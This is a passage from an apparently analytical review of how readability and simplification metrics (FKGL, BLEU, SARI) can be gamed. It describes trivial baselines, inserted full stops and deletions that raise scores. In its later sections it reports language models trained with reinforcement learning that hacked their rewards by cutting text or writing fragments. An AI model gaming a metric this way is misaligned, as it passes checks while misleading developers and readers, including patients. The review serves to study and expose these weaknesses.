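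Later developers have made other changes. *MUSS* (2020), on a multilingual simplification system, used an updated version from Alva-Manchego and colleagues' package that fixed bugs in the traditional program, and the system's developers rescored earlier systems for a fair comparison. Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track*, found that the version distributed by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, gave significantly different scores for some passages. They kept the original for their shared task because, to their knowledge, it was the only version shown to correlate with human judgements. This choice is reasonable, but it means accepting problems that the newer version is meant to fix.

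### An error in the published grades

The FKGL grades in the 2021 paper do not quite follow from the averages published alongside them. They do if the program cut the average sentence length down to a whole number before applying the formula:

| System | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | FKGL with exact length | FKGL with whole-number length | Published FKGL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dress-Ls | 14.392 | 1.284 | 5.17 | 5.02 | 5.024 |
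| EncDecA | 16.986 | 1.280 | 6.14 | 5.75 | 5.757 |
| Hybrid | 12.382 | 1.329 | 4.92 | 4.77 | 4.775 |

EncDecA gains the most, because its average was just short of 17 and the program treated it as 16.

The same error explains some jumps in the results. As Tanprasert and Kauchak added "the" to more of Dress-Ls's sentences, the grade fell from 5.024 to 4.887 at 60% of sentences, then jumped to 5.256 at 70%. Between those two points the average sentence length passes 15 words, and the formula adds 0.39 to the grade for each whole word. EncDecA's grade jumps at the first step, when its average passes 17. The other three systems' grades also jump where their averages reach the next whole number. With exact lengths, adding "the" would have raised Dress-Ls's grade steadily from the start, so the apparent small improvement from this edit is an artefact.

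Tanprasert and Kauchak used a free Python script to calculate FKGL, and the sample scores that come with it show the same fault. Together, the sample's readability scores imply a text of 186 words in ten sentences, or 18.6 words per sentence. Two of the other formulas use 18.6, but the Flesch-Kincaid grade of 5.32 is only possible with 18. The correct grade is 5.56. The likely cause is that Python 2, an old version of the language, discards the remainder when it divides one whole number by another.

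The script also seems to have counted each inserted full stop as a word with no syllables. Adding stops should leave the average syllables per word at 1.284, but the published grade of 1.415 requires about 1.21, which is close to the 1.20 that counting the stops as words would give. With both errors corrected, a stop in every sentence would lower Dress-Ls's grade from 5.17 to 2.37, a fall of 2.8 grades instead of the reported 3.6.

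FKGL can be gamed even when the counting is correct. Inserting full stops in 10% of the sentences would still have put Dress-Ls first, at 4.66 against Hybrid's 4.92.

### How programs that calculate FKGL differ

The formula is fixed, but programs have to decide what counts as a word, a syllable or a sentence, and how to handle extreme results. Zhang and Lapata's own grades for the five systems, such as 4.21 for Dress-Ls and 4.01 for Hybrid, were 0.65 to 0.81 lower than those in the 2021 paper, presumably because the code or the preparation of the text differed. Dress-Ls and Hybrid differed by only about 0.2 in either paper, so comparing a grade from one paper with a grade from the other would be worthless.

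Alva-Manchego and colleagues based their FKGL program on the same script that Tanprasert and Kauchak used. They moved it to Python 3, in which ordinary division keeps the fraction, and fixed errors such as counting line breaks as words. Another program based on the script takes one sentence per line as input. It would ignore a full stop in the middle of a line unless the user had first run a program that splits text at full stops.

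The Ruby library mscharkow-textstats also appears to have the whole-number error. Its *String#avg_sentence_length* method converts the average to a decimal only after the division has dropped the fraction.

Some programs include rules that would blunt the tricks described so far, whether or not their developers had gaming in mind:

- textmetrics limits the grade to between 0 and 18 by default. The bad medicine warning in the first section would score 0 instead of −2.6. This hides the impossible grade, which was a useful sign that something had gone wrong.
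- *py readability metrics*, a Python library, requires at least 100 words. That rules out scoring single sentences, but a developer can still score a whole test set at once.
- A script from Standard Ebooks, a publisher of free e-books, calculates Reading Ease and leaves sentences of one or two words out of its sentence count while still counting their words. "Go. Go. Go." therefore becomes one sentence of three words, and a million repetitions would get a terrible score instead of a perfect one. A fragment of three words still counts as a sentence.

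Researchers who report FKGL should therefore name the program and version they used and explain how they divided the text into sentences. Even then, readers can only compare grades that the same program computed from text prepared in the same way.

### Reporting the averages instead

Tanprasert and Kauchak recommend that researchers stop using FKGL to evaluate simplification systems. They suggest that papers instead report average sentence length and syllables per word separately, along with other statistics such as the share of sentences that the system split. These statistics are meant to describe what a system did, without assuming that lower is better. The table combines Tanprasert and Kauchak's figures with Zhang and Lapata's counts of edits per sentence.

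| Text | Words per sentence | Syllables per word | Sentences split | Words deleted | Words substituted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.08 | 1.346 | 0% | – | – |
| Human reference | 12.74 | 1.263 | 1.9% | 10.26 | 3.44 |
| Dress-Ls | 14.39 | 1.284 | 1.2% | 8.38 | 1.11 |
| Dress | 14.22 | 1.276 | 1.2% | 8.53 | 1.37 |
| EncDecA | 16.99 | 1.280 | 0.6% | 5.96 | 1.69 |
| Hybrid | 12.38 | 1.329 | 0% | 10.19 | 0.12 |
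| PBMT-R | 22.93 | 1.304 | 1.3% | 0.68 | 1.50 |

These numbers show that Hybrid got its good grade by deleting text. It produced the shortest sentences without splitting any, and its words were nearly as long as those in the original. The edit counts confirm that it removed about ten words per sentence and replaced almost none. Splitting, which Tanprasert and Kauchak regard as a likely source of unintentional gaming, played little part in these five systems, none of which split more than about one sentence in 75.

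The proposal also works well against the edit that put Dress-Ls first. Inserting full stops at random in 10% of its sentences would reduce the average length from 14.4 words to 13.1, leave syllables per word unchanged and raise the share of split sentences from 1.2% to about 11%, compared with 1.9% for the human editors. A reader could see from these figures why the grade had fallen and would have reason to check the splits, but could not tell that the splits were nonsense.

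Other edits would be harder to detect. Adding one "the" to every Dress-Ls sentence would lower syllables per word from 1.284 to about 1.266, close to the human figure of 1.263. Anyone who treated the human averages as targets would count that as progress, although each sentence would also be a word longer. Hybrid is the system closest to the human editors on sentence length. Shuffling the words of every sentence would change none of the three figures.

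So a developer could game the separate averages about as easily as the grade. But because they are not combined into a single score, a change in one cannot mask a change in another. Tanprasert and Kauchak present them as a starting point, and Alva-Manchego and colleagues' package already reports several more measures, including how much of the input's length remains and how many sentences the system returned unchanged. On a set of Wikipedia sentences, Dress-Ls returned 26% of its input unchanged. Sentence length, syllables per word and the share of split sentences would not have revealed this.

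## Systems that only copy or cut the input

Researchers often run two simple programs on a test set to see what scores a system can get without rewriting anything. One returns every sentence unchanged, which simplifies nothing. The other cuts the last 20% of the words from each sentence, which leaves most of them unfinished. *Revisiting non-English Text Simplification* (Ryan, Naous and Xu, 2023) used both as baselines on 27 collections of text in 12 languages.

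Copying the input leaves its FKGL grade unchanged, but cutting words can lower it. The hospital sentence ("The physician told the patient to take one tablet each morning with water and return to the hospital on Monday") has 20 words, so the program removes the last four. That leaves 16 words and 23 syllables, and the grade falls from 9.91 to 0.39 × 16 + 11.8 × 23/16 − 15.59, or 7.61. The sentence now ends with "return to" and omits where and when the patient should go.

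### Why BLEU favours the copy

*BLEU is Not Suitable for the Evaluation of Text Simplification* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) compared unchanged sentences with good human rewrites. Four people took a standard test set of 359 Wikipedia sentences and split the long ones without otherwise simplifying them. On average, each person split 72% of the sentences. Three native English speakers rated the first 70 sentences of each version. The table gives BLEU on the 0-to-100 scale that most papers use.

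| Measure | Unchanged input | Human splits (average of four) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU with eight references | 94.63 | 73.03 |
| BLEU with one reference | 59.85 | 43.90 |
| Grammaticality (1 to 5) | 4.80 | 4.43 |
| Meaning preservation (1 to 5) | 5.00 | 4.70 |

The raters found the splits only slightly worse on both questions, but BLEU fell by more than a fifth. The eight references came from crowd workers who mostly replaced difficult words and did not split sentences or delete content, so even when a person split a sentence well, no reference contained a similar split.

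The copy scores so well because people who simplify a sentence leave most of it alone, and they change different parts. Suppose one person changes only "physician" to "doctor" in the hospital sentence, and another changes only "tablet" to "pill". BLEU counts a sequence of up to four words as correct if it occurs in either reference. Every sequence containing "physician" matches the second reference, every sequence containing "tablet" matches the first, and no sequence is long enough to contain both words. The unchanged sentence therefore scores 100, although both people thought it needed simplifying. It would score 91 against the first reference alone and 87 against the second alone.

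More varied references lower the BLEU score of an unchanged copy only a little. ASSET, a later test set, has the same 359 input sentences with ten references each, and its writers were free to split, cut and rephrase. *An Unsupervised Method for Building Sentence Simplification Corpora in Multiple Languages* (2021) reports that the copy scores 92.81 on ASSET and 99.36 with the older eight references.

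Sulem and colleagues suspected that BLEU mostly measures how little a system changes its input. Among seven outputs without any splits, BLEU's rank correlation with closeness to the input was 0.82. Its correlation with human ratings of meaning preservation for these outputs was 0.89, and such agreement is the usual argument for keeping BLEU. But when they added the human splits, that correlation fell to 0.13. Counting the differences between output and input did better (0.51) and requires no references.

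### Why SARI favours the cut

An unchanged copy of the input can earn SARI points only for the words it keeps. *Simple and Effective Text Simplification Using Semantic and Neural Methods* (Sulem, Abend and Rappoport, 2018) reports that the copy scored 0 for adding, 76.31 for keeping and 0 for deleting on the 359 sentences, an average of 25.44. A perfect score for keeping would raise the average only to 33.3.

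Cutting a few words earns some credit for deletion and usually costs little for keeping. For example, take the input "Patients should generally take one whole tablet with some water" and the reference "Take one pill with water". The reference keeps four of the ten input words, deletes six and adds "pill". Dropping the last two words gives "Patients should generally take one whole tablet with". Of the two deletions, "some" is correct and "water" is wrong. Counting single words only, and using F1 for all three parts, the scores are:

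| Output | Adding | Keeping | Deleting | SARI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0 | 57 | 0 | 19 |
| Last two words cut | 0 | 50 | 25 | 25 |

Deleting two words at random would get 1.2 right on average, so this cut is worse than chance, yet it still raises the score. If the program scored deletion by precision alone, the cut would get a deletion score of 50 and a SARI of 33.

The same thing happens on real test sets. The table combines results from Ryan and colleagues, *MUSS* (which includes both baselines for French), and *A New Dataset and Empirical Study for Sentence Simplification in Chinese* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023). The last column gives the best model each study trained.

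| Test set | Copy (SARI) | Last 20% cut (SARI) | Best trained model (SARI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASSET (English) | 20.73 | 29.66 | 42.77 |
| Newsela (English) | 26.17 | 32.90 | 40.18 |
| WikiAuto (English) | 20.93 | 31.45 | 42.48 |
| Newsela (Spanish) | 24.21 | 31.64 | 35.36 |
| ALECTOR (French) | 26.16 | 33.44 | 41.73 |
| CSS (Chinese, by character) | 29.08 | 32.95 | 37.57 |

On the English sets, cutting adds between 6.7 and 10.5 points, at least 40% of the gap between the copy's score and the best model's. All of Ryan and colleagues' trained English models still beat the cut, but some of the models for other languages do not. A model trained on about 17,000 pairs of Spanish news sentences scores 29.89, almost two points below the cut.

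Zhao, Chen and colleagues warn in *Semi-Supervised Text Simplification with Back-Translation and Asymmetric Denoising Autoencoders* (2020) that SARI rewards deletion even when the output is ungrammatical or irrelevant. One of their comparison systems, a plain neural network, had the second-best SARI score of 13 systems on Newsela (39.18), mainly because of a deletion score of 80.76. The same system came last of the five in their human evaluation for fluency, meaning preservation and simplicity.

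Kumar, Mou and colleagues (2020), in *Iterative Edit-Based Unsupervised Sentence Simplification*, tested a crude program that deletes every word occurring 250 times or fewer in the simple sentences of the training data. This removes most of the words that carry specific information. On Newsela, the program still got a SARI score of 28.39, ahead of Dress-Ls (26.63) and the researchers' preferred version of their own system (27.11).

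These Newsela figures probably exaggerate the problem. Zhao and colleagues confirmed with SARI's creators that the original script works only with eight references, and noted that several papers had used it on test sets with one. Kumar and colleagues list a keeping score of 7.4 for Dress-Ls, while Zhao and colleagues got 41.97 with their own script for single references. When keeping scores are this low, the overall score depends almost entirely on deletion. The same misuse would explain the implausibly low keeping score in Tanprasert and Kauchak's experiment better than a mix-up of input sentences would, since their average for Dress-Ls was 0.074 on a scale of 0 to 1, which equals 7.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. But the neural network's high score came from the corrected script, so fixing the script does not remove the reward for deletion.

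Human ratings of simplicity can reward cutting too. In Sulem and colleagues' test of their own systems, one input sentence says that the Viking leader Rollo swore fealty to Charles, converted to Christianity and promised to defend northern France. One system cut it to "Rollo swore fealty to Charles." The raters gave this the maximum for simplicity and grammaticality, but only 2 out of 5 for meaning preservation.

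### Whether FKGL and BLEU together are enough

It is reasonable to report both FKGL and BLEU, because a bad output that scores well on one can score poorly on the other. In Kumar and colleagues' Newsela results, the copy's BLEU score (21.30) was close to that of Dress-Ls (24.25), but its FKGL was 8.62 compared with 4.21. The program that deletes rare words had an FKGL of −0.23, far below the human references at 3.20, but its BLEU score was only 11.79.

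A program can get around this by copying the input, which scores well on BLEU, and adding a full stop, which lowers the FKGL. The following calculation uses the hospital sentence and the two references from before ("doctor" in one, "pill" in the other). BLEU programs usually count a full stop as a word, so the original has 21 words here.

With an extra stop after "each", the output has 22. All the sequences that don't contain the new stop still match a reference. The matches are 21 of 22 single words, 19 of 21 pairs, 17 of 20 triples and 15 of 19 sequences of four. BLEU is the fourth root of the product of these shares:

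(21/22 × 19/21 × 17/20 × 15/19)^(1/4) = 0.873, or 87 out of 100

The output is longer than the references, so it gets no length penalty. A competent editor might instead split the sentence like this: "The physician told the patient to take one tablet each morning with water. The patient must also return to the hospital on Monday."

| Output | FKGL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 9.91 | 100 |
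| Copy with a stop after "each" | 6.01 | 87 |
| Copy with a stop after the first "The" | 6.01 | 91 |
| Last four words cut | 7.61 | 75 |
| Proper split | 6.85 | 72 |

The copy with a stray full stop beats the proper split on both metrics. The editor had to add words to make the second half a complete sentence, and BLEU counts most of those words as errors, while FKGL counts them as extra length. Putting the full stop after the first "The" improves the BLEU score further, because a stop near the edge of a sentence breaks fewer of the word sequences that BLEU matches. Reporting both metrics is therefore not enough to detect this kind of gaming, at least with references like these.

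The editor would have scored much higher if one of the references had been split in the same way. Sulem and colleagues tested this remedy by using their human splits as the references for six systems that mainly split sentences. BLEU still correlated negatively with rated simplicity (−0.70), though six systems are too few to estimate the size of the correlation reliably.

Botha, Faruqui and colleagues ran almost the same attack on a real test set, WebSplit, as a baseline for systems that split sentences (*Learning To Split and Rephrase From Wikipedia Edit History*, 2018). Their program, SplitHalf, puts a full stop at the midpoint of every sentence. The references in WebSplit are split into 2.5 sentences on average.

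| Output | BLEU | Words per sentence (including punctuation) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 58.7 | 20.5 |
| SplitHalf | 55.7 | 10.8 |
| Previous best system | 30.5 | 11.8 |
| Botha and colleagues' best model | 62.4 | 11.0 |
| References | – | 10.9 |

SplitHalf scored only three BLEU points below the copy and halved the length of the sentences. Botha and colleagues did not calculate FKGL, but halving the sentences would lower it by up to 3.8 grades. A developer who reported SplitHalf's BLEU and FKGL could have claimed a large improvement over the previous best system. That system was poor, with only 22% of its sentences judged correct in a manual check. But SplitHalf also scored less than seven BLEU points below the best model, which had 95% of its sentences judged correct in the same check.

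WebSplit may be unusually easy to score well on. *Small but Mighty* (2020), a study of tests for sentence splitting, found that 100 sentences sampled from it fitted three grammatical patterns. Most of the set's sentences are short and need only one split. But on Botha and colleagues' more varied set of Wikipedia sentences, SplitHalf scored 71.7, even closer to the best model's 76.1.

### Attempts to fix the scores

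iBLEU subtracts a penalty for similarity to the input. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2017), in *A Constrained Sequence-to-Sequence Neural Model for Sentence Simplification*, used it with these weights:

iBLEU = 0.9 × BLEU(output, references) − 0.1 × BLEU(output, input)

A copy overlaps completely with the input, so it loses ten points. On Zhang and colleagues' test set, which has one reference per sentence, the copy scored 0.9 × 28.19 − 10, or 15.37. Their best system scored 20.26. The penalty widened the gap between the two from 1.25 points in BLEU alone to 4.89. One existing system scored 15.33, just below the copy, and had left 99 of 120 sampled sentences unchanged.

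With eight references, however, a ten-point penalty is too small. In Sulem and colleagues' comparison, the copy would score 0.9 × 94.63 − 10, or 75.2. The human splits could score at most 65.7, even if they shared no words with the input. iBLEU doesn't stop the combined attack either. In the hospital example, the copy with a full stop after "each" would score 70 and the proper split 57. Both outputs take all their matching words from the input, so the penalty reduces both scores by the same proportion.

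Zhao and colleagues instead chose between versions of their model mainly by SARI, but ignored any version with a BLEU score below 20 on Newsela or 70 on the Wikipedia test set. This is a sensible guard against excessive deletion. A neural network that they trained on a tenth of the Newsela data scored a respectable 34.16 on SARI but only 2.34 on BLEU, so the threshold would have excluded it. But a minimum BLEU score can never exclude a copy, and a copy with one stray full stop per sentence would probably pass too.

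Kumar and colleagues combined SARI and BLEU by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. This worked well on Newsela, where three volunteers rated 30 sentences from each of seven systems, and the geometric mean ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the average rating. SARI alone ranked Dress-Ls last, although the volunteers ranked it first; the faulty script may have contributed to that. On the Wikipedia test set, where the copy's BLEU score is 99.39, the geometric mean would give the copy 52.6, slightly more than the neural system UNTS (52.5). Kumar and colleagues did not use it there, partly for this reason.

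The simplest measure is to print both baselines' scores beside those of every system, as Yang and colleagues did for Chinese. The comparison shows that the copy scored 88.77 on BLEU and the cut 76.36, both higher than the 65.31 for one person's simplification scored against another's. On SARI, GPT-3.5, a language model from 2023, scored 31.95 with no examples to follow, below the cut's 32.95, and 39.32 with five examples. Nobody rated its output, so it is unclear whether the score without examples reflects bad simplifications or just a different style from the references.

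Beating both the copy and the cut baselines is weak evidence of simplification. Yang and colleagues' best trained model beat both by almost five points on SARI, but it mostly repeated its input with a few small changes, and its average human rating for simplicity was 1.66 out of 5. Another model with a lower SARI score (36.27) was rated 2.76 for simplicity. Papers that report FKGL would also need a baseline like SplitHalf, because neither the copy nor the cut shows how much a system could improve its score with badly placed full stops.

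## Models trained or prompted to improve the score

A developer can train a model to lower the grade instead of choosing the edits by hand. In reinforcement learning, a model writes text, a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score, called the reward, can come from any formula a program can calculate, including FKGL.

### How a readability formula becomes a reward

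In a common version of the method, the model rewrites the same text several times. Training then makes the versions that score better than the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the reward depends only on lowering the FKGL grade, and the model produces four versions of the hospital sentence ("The physician told the patient to take one tablet each morning with water and return to the hospital on Monday").

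| Version | FKGL | Grades better than the average of all four (7.16) | Grades better than the average without the copy (6.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 9.91 | −2.75 | – |
| Proper split into two sentences | 6.85 | 0.31 | −0.61 |
| Stray full stop after "each" | 6.01 | 1.15 | 0.23 |
| Cut off after "morning" | 5.86 | 1.30 | 0.38 |

At first, training makes the proper split slightly more likely and the two bad edits much more likely. Once the model stops copying its input, the average score improves to 6.24. The proper split, which is the only good rewrite, then scores worse than average, so training makes it less likely from then on.

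Bad edits are also easier for a model to find than good ones. Cutting off the end of a sentence takes no knowledge of grammar or medicine, while splitting it properly requires putting a new subject and verb in the right place. Training can only reinforce edits the model has produced, and a model that varies its output at random will produce far more deletions than good splits.

### An editing program rewarded for reading ease

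Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026), in *RLDE*, measured what happens when a reward of this kind has no check on meaning. They trained a program to edit essays, most of them by people learning English. The program goes through a paragraph one sentence at a time and decides whether to leave the sentence alone or to insert, delete or replace a few words. A separate network picks the words, up to five at a time, and a language model supplies any new ones. Each edit earns this reward:

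Reward = 0.40 × R + 0.35 × F + 0.25 × G − 2.0 × M − 1.5 × L

R, F and G are the improvements in Flesch Reading Ease, fluency and grammar, after rescaling. Fluency here means how predictable the words are to GPT-2, an early language model. M and L are penalties for lost meaning and lost length:

M = max(0, 0.85 − similarity of the paragraph before and after the edit)

L = max(0, 0.80 − length after the edit ÷ length before it)

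The similarity comes from Sentence-BERT, a model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Identical texts have a similarity of 1. Each penalty applies only when an edit crosses its threshold.

In one of the paper's examples, the program edited "The overall quality of the report was very extremely bad and confusing" by replacing "very extremely bad" with "poor". By a hand count, this raises Reading Ease from 39.6 to 52.9. Deleting "and confusing" as well would raise it to 61.2 but remove one of the sentence's two criticisms. Because that deletion improves the score, only the penalties can discourage it.

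Parkar and colleagues then trained versions with one part of the reward missing:

| Version | Gain in reading ease | Meaning retention | Length ratio | Correction success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | +10.1 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 56.2% |
| No meaning penalty | +14.2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 18.5% |
| No grammar reward | +11.2 | 0.88 | – | 31.2% |
| No readability reward | +2.4 | 0.95 | – | 55.1% |

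Without the meaning penalty, the program deleted almost half the text. It edited the text worst of the four but got the best reading-ease score, so a developer who looked only at that score would have chosen it.

The retention figures are weaker evidence than they look because they come from Sentence-BERT, which also supplied the penalty, and training on a measure tends to improve it. The fall in the correction success rate is more convincing because corrections were not part of the reward.

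Three language specialists rated the full version's edits to 200 paragraphs. They gave it 4.9 out of 5 for meaning preservation and 4.4 for overall quality, compared with 2.5 for the unedited essays. They did not rate the other versions. The version that deleted half the text is plainly worse even without ratings, but ratings would have helped compare the full version with the one without the readability reward, which had almost the same correction success rate. The readability reward mainly added 7.7 points of reading ease, and nobody tested whether readers would notice the difference.

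The penalties also don't limit cumulative changes, because they compare the paragraph only with its version before the latest edit. Five edits that each removed a fifth of the text would leave about a third of it (0.8 to the power of 5 is 0.33) without any length penalty. The limit of five words per edit makes such large cuts unlikely, but it also means that the length penalty rarely applies. Five words are more than a fifth of a paragraph only if it has fewer than 25 words, and the average test paragraph had about 65.

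Small deletions can still add up. The program would need at least six deletions of the maximum size to remove 45% of an average paragraph. It is unclear how the meaning penalty prevented this, since removing five words out of 65 would usually leave the similarity well above 0.85. The reported effect is larger than the design suggests. Comparing each draft with the original would be safer.

### Rewarding a target instead of the lowest grade

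A developer can also reward the model for reaching a particular grade. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *Keep it Simple*, took their targets from Newsela, the collection of news articles that editors rewrote for children. They looked at how far the editors had lowered the FKGL of paragraphs at each starting grade, and fitted a rule. For a paragraph that starts at a grade F between 4 and 12, the target drop is 0.5 × F − 1.9. The score is highest at the target and falls on both sides:

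Score = 1 − |actual drop − target drop| ÷ target drop, with a minimum of 0

(The code printed in the paper omits the absolute value and would give an unchanged paragraph full marks. This is presumably a slip, because the paper describes the score as closeness to the target.)

The hospital sentence starts at grade 9.91, so its target drop is 3.06. The proper split now scores 1.00, the version with the stray full stop 0.72 and the version that ends at "morning" 0.67, which is the right order. A fixed lower limit, like the grade of 4 in the 2023 model by Flores and colleagues, would not have produced this order, because all these versions are above grade 5.

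But a bad rewrite can hit the target too. "The physician told the patient to take one tablet each morning with water" has a grade of 6.73 and scores 0.96. It is fluent but leaves out the return to the hospital.

Laban and colleagues therefore multiplied the grade score by scores for vocabulary, fluency and content, so a high score on one part cannot offset a very low score on another, as it can in Parkar and colleagues' sum. For the content score, the program hides about 40% of the words in the original and a second model predicts them from the rewrite. Two further rules set the reward to zero if the rewrite is shorter than 60% or longer than 150% of the original, or if it contains a name that is not in the original. The shortened hospital sentence is 65% of the original length and passes both rules, so only the content score would lower its reward.

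Laban and colleagues first scored fluency using a language model's estimate of how probable the text was. A model in training can learn to exploit such an estimate, for example by changing capital letters, so they added a second program to distinguish that model's output from real paragraphs, and retrained it throughout the model's training.

They also trained three versions that each lacked one part of the reward. The table includes Lexile, a commercial readability measure that was not part of the reward.

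| Version | SARI | BLEU | Paragraphs with lower FKGL | Paragraphs with lower Lexile | Length ratio | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 0.709 | 0.526 | 100% | 72% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| No fluency | 0.718 | 0.611 | 99% | 95% | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| No content | 0.695 | 0.591 | 100% | 65% | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No simplicity | 0.672 | 0.617 | 51% | 23% | 0.92 | 0.81 |

The version without the fluency score wrote text like "NASA's Curiosity rover. celebrated. A major milestone — 3,000 days on. The of." It still scored better than the full version on SARI, BLEU, Lexile and the content score. The model had learned roughly the attack from the previous section, in which a program copies the input and adds full stops. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that this shows a limitation of BLEU and SARI. A second readability measure may not be a reliable check either, since Lexile favoured the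 fragments more strongly than FKGL did.

It is puzzling that the version trained without the content score scored higher on it than the full version, 0.70 compared with 0.64, and kept more of the original's length. That version left out the name of the planet Mars in the paper's example, but the averages give no sign that training with the content score helped preserve content. The full version also left out information. Where a news story said that libraries had held 54 of 70 planned children's camps "virtually", the rewrite said they "were held mostly".

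A target that suits one kind of text may also be wrong for another. *Health Text Simplification* (Rahman, Irbaz and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection of cancer information that three specialist nurses simplified by hand, lowering the average grade from 8.5 to 7.4. A model trained to meet the rule based on news articles would have to lower the grade by 2.35, about twice as much as the nurses did.

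TESLEA, an earlier system, rewarded a low FKGL, similarity to the original and common words. Rahman and colleagues kept the first two rewards in their own version but dropped the third because it would penalise rare but medically important words.

### Rewards that do not use a readability formula

Replacing the Flesch-Kincaid formula removes some of its weaknesses. *Right at My Level* (Jeong, Park and Yu, 2026) trains a model to simplify Wikipedia articles for people learning English, Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The main reward is the share of content words at or below the learner's level, according to standard vocabulary lists, so adding stray full stops does not raise it.

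However, deletion and padding still raise the score. If six of a text's ten content words are easy, the score is 60%. Deleting two of the hard words raises it to 75%, and adding ten easy words raises it to 80%. Replacing two hard words with easy ones, which is what the developer wants, also gives 80%.

Jeong and colleagues therefore added two more rewards. For meaning, a model checks whether each original sentence implies the matching part of the rewrite, and vice versa. The pair scores 1 if both hold and 0.5 if only one does. A rewrite with fewer sentences than the original gets no meaning reward, which discourages the rewriting model from dropping or merging sentences. For naturalness, a language-model judge compares the rewrite with the original. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

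| Version | Vocabulary | Meaning | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| All three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| No meaning reward | 84.0 | 52.7 | 83.1 |
| No naturalness reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |

Removing either check improved the vocabulary score, just as removing the meaning penalty improved the reading-ease score in Parkar and colleagues' study. Each check seems to catch only one kind of fault. Without the meaning reward, naturalness stayed at 83.1, so the model was writing natural text that no longer matched the original. The judges did not mark the text down for this, although they had the original for comparison.

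Errors remained with all three rewards. One beginner-level rewrite says that the astronaut Judith Resnik "died in the Space Shuttle Challenger problem", where the original has "disaster". No people rated the output. The evaluation used different judges of naturalness from the one used in training, but it measured meaning with the same method as the training reward.

In one system for Russian, the gap between a trained score and human ratings was large. Mustakova and Sorokin (2026), in *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning*, simplified texts to levels A1 (beginner), A2 and B1 of the European scale for language learners. They trained a scoring model to estimate a text's level, used it to pick a preferred and a rejected rewrite for each input, and trained the simplifier on these pairs.

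According to the scoring model, the best version of the simplifier reached the A1 level every time. Three native speakers gave its A1 texts only 3.1 to 3.3 out of 5 for fluency and 3.5 for meaning preservation. They rated its A2 and B1 texts between 4.3 and 4.9 on both measures.

The A1 sentences averaged 3.5 words, against 17.8 in the originals. One source text explains that builders packed the city's houses together because land was so expensive, and that the windows of cheap flats often faced dark courtyards. In translation, the A1 version begins "The city is expensive. The houses are close together." It omits the cheap flats and the price of land. A beginner's vocabulary makes some loss unavoidable, but the choice of training pairs may have made it worse. For A1, the preferred rewrite was generally the simplest one available, while the pairs for the other two levels included some rejected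 rewrites that were too simple and others that were too hard.

An earlier version of the simplifier had the opposite problem and wrote B1 texts that were too hard. For B1, Mustakova and Sorokin had always preferred the most complex candidate and rejected the simplest. On science texts, the share of B1 outputs at the right level fell from 74% before training to 10% after it. Mustakova and Sorokin warn that using the same scoring model for training and evaluation may have inflated their results.

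Rewards based on human-written references have the same problem. Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) used SARI as the reward in *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*. Before training, their model often kept writing past the end of its answer. These outputs frequently scored higher than they did with the extra text removed, because that text happened to contain word sequences from the reference.

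The researchers responded by reducing the reward for any output more than five words longer than the reference. For example, a 30-word output keeps only 14% of its reward if the reference has 20 words. The share of outputs that triggered this penalty fell from almost half to 5% or less. The researchers also subtracted 0.5 from the reward for an exact copy of the input, but a copy with one stray full stop would avoid that penalty, and there is no penalty for outputs that are too short.

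On this evidence, adding checks mostly shifts the problem to whatever those checks measure badly. The text can still improve substantially, as the human ratings of Parkar and colleagues' full version suggest. But a developer cannot use the same checks to find out whether they worked, because the model was trained to produce text that passes them.

### Retrying until the grade is low enough

A developer can aim for a low grade without training a model. MediClear, the diabetes program from the first section, does this by retrying answers that score above grade 6. Kafle and colleagues report that 29 of 30 answers met the target and the exception scored 6.19. This shows that a language model can hit a numerical target in a few attempts, but it is weak evidence of better answers, because the program used the same score to decide when to stop.

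A retry loop puts much less pressure on the text than training does. It chooses from a handful of attempts and has no reason to go below the target once it has met it. But MediClear's instructions push the model towards the formula directly. They print the FKGL equation, demand that at least 70% of words have one syllable, and set limits of 14 words per sentence and 1.5 syllables per word. (A text at exactly those limits would score 7.57, so staying within them does not guarantee success.)

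If an answer fails, the next message tells the model to split every sentence of more than ten words and replace long words. The message forbids adding new information but does not tell the model to keep existing information.

The instructions also list about 30 word substitutions, one of which replaces "glycated haemoglobin" with "blood sugar test". The glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c) test reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months, whereas a finger-prick test gives the level at that moment. One of the 30 questions was "What is an HbA1c test?", and a patient who asks it needs to know how the two tests differ.

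The comparison with unsimplified answers probably exaggerates the benefit. The prompt for those answers told the model it was serving a professional user and should write in a formal, academic tone. A fairer comparison would have used ordinary answers written for patients.

Kafle and colleagues list freedom from factual errors as a high-priority requirement, but they don't report checking accuracy or testing what patients understood. Ten people gave 49 ratings of the simplified answers, which averaged 4.76 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 4.02 for trustworthiness. The trustworthiness ratings don't establish accuracy, because readers can trust a wrong answer. Five of the ten had a medical or healthcare background and were better placed to spot mistakes, but they seem to have given very few of the ratings. Their average for ease was 3.50, compared with 4.78 for the others, and the overall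 average of 4.76 is possible only if almost all the ratings came from the other five.

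## Readability scores compared with human ratings

A program trained or prompted to lower the Flesch-Kincaid grade of its text will usually succeed, so the grade cannot show whether the text improved. To test whether a metric measures readability, researchers have people rate a set of texts and calculate how closely the metric's scores correlate with the ratings.

### What a correlation can miss

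Most studies report Pearson's r, which is 1 when scores and ratings rise together in a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in ratings that the scores account for, which is less than 3% when r is 0.16.

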